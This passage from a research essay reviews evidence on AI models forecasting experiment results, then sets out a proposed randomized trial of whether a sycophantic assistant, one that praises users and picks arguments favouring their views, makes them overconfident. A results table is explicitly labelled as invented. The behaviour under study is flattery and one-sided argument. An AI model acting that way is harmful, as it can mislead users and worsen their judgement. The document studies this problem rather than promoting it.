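While field trials are scarce, researchers could ask an AI to predict a trial's result and use the prediction as a starting estimate. Ashokkumar and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) tested this approach on 70 American survey experiments with almost 120,000 participants. GPT-4 predicted how people with various profiles would answer under each condition. According to Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, the predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones but were about twice as large. Averaging the predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone.

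Newer models seem to do better on size. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the published plans of economic studies whose results came out after the models' training data ended. The figures below are for 862 effects from 21 papers:

| Forecast | Median error | Mean error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.053 SD | 0.098 SD |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.082 SD | 0.122 SD |

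Part of each error comes from noise in the studies. Where Vivalt could remove that noise, the typical (root-mean-square) error was about 0.12 SD for GPT-6 Astra, against 0.20 for a forecaster who always predicted no effect. The models also gave ranges meant to contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges did so between 75% and 83% of the time, so their stated uncertainty was fairly accurate.

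A typical error of 0.12 SD is much smaller than the 0.21 from the invented linking model. If taken at face value, it would make an AI forecast the best available starting point for a trial of sycophancy. But the studies were mostly economic trials with detailed plans, and only about a tenth of the questions that Vivalt's models extracted from those plans survived matching and screening. We don't know whether forecasts would be as accurate for trials of AI assistants, where there is far less past research to learn from. Most of the experts Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed predicted the wrong direction for that experiment's result, and a model trained on the same literature may make the same mistake.

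Forecasting errors also differ between fields. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked five models how much various ideas would change the performance of machine-learning programs. The best model got the direction right 82% of the time but predicted changes about 0.6 times as large as the real ones. GPT-4 had overestimated the effects in surveys, so researchers cannot correct a forecast about sycophancy with a factor from another field.

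Forecasts are least reliable on the details that reweighting depends on, such as how an effect differs between types of people or questions. *The AI interviewer* cites a project that repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 in place of people. The project reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports that simulated survey respondents exaggerate the differences between demographic groups. One proposed remedy is to give the model detailed personal information, but the title of a paper on such simulations, *Digital twins are funhouse mirrors*, suggests that they still distort the people they represent.

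Researchers also risk counting evidence twice. A model's forecast of a field trial probably already draws on reports of the laboratory experiments, so combining it with a prediction from those experiments as if the two were independent would make the result look more certain than it is. Researchers should start with one of the two estimates and then correct it with data from a trial.

### A study of whether sycophancy makes users overconfident

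The question needs a definition of overconfidence that real life can check. Here it means

overconfidence = average stated probability − share of predictions that came true.

With a company's help, researchers could recruit 4,000 regular users of one assistant and randomly give each of them one of four versions for ten weeks. Two versions would choose arguments as the assistant normally does, and two would always include the best case against the user's view. Within each pair, one version would praise users as usual and the other would not. Earlier experiments suggest that one-sided information does more harm than flattery. Researchers could test the two separately without recruiting more people, because each comparison would use all 4,000.

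Each week, users would write four predictions about their own lives that they could check within a month, such as whether a landlord will agree to a repair or a job application will lead to an interview. They would state a probability for each before consulting anyone. The software would then randomly pick two predictions for users to discuss with the assistant and ask them not to discuss the other two. Afterward, users would give a final probability for all four. The undiscussed predictions would provide the no-AI control that many experiments have lacked. Because users would write their predictions before the discussion, a flattering version of the assistant couldn't influence which ones they chose.

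The results might look like these invented figures:

| | Average confidence | Came true | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual arguments, discussed | 73% | 63% | 10 points |
| Both sides, discussed | 72% | 64% | 8 points |
| Usual arguments, not discussed | 71% | 60% | 11 points |

In this case, one-sidedness would add 2 points of overconfidence, 1 from higher confidence and 1 from lower accuracy. People would still be slightly better calibrated with the ordinary assistant than with no assistant.

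If overconfidence, measured for each person over 20 discussed predictions, had a standard deviation of about 14 points across people, a comparison of 1,400 users with 1,400 others would have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference at the strict threshold of p < .005. Starting with 2,000 per group would allow for 30% dropping out. Researchers would check a sample of outcomes against emails or receipts, since people may remember their predictions as more accurate than they were. Human readers would also label 1,000 of the conversations to confirm that the versions differed as intended and that the both-sides version didn't simply give better information.

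Before the ten weeks began, everyone would play the number game and discuss a past quarrel with their assigned version, which would give laboratory effects for the same people and versions. One trial would provide only a couple of pairs for the linking model, so other companies would have to run the same study before anyone could estimate a slope. Six months later, everyone would make 20 more predictions without AI, to show whether any overconfidence caused by the conversations had lasted.

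The researchers should say in advance which results would change their minds. With 1,400 users in each group, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 1.1 points above and below the estimate. An estimate of zero would therefore rule out an average harm of 2 points from this assistant's one-sidedness, but not rare severe harms.
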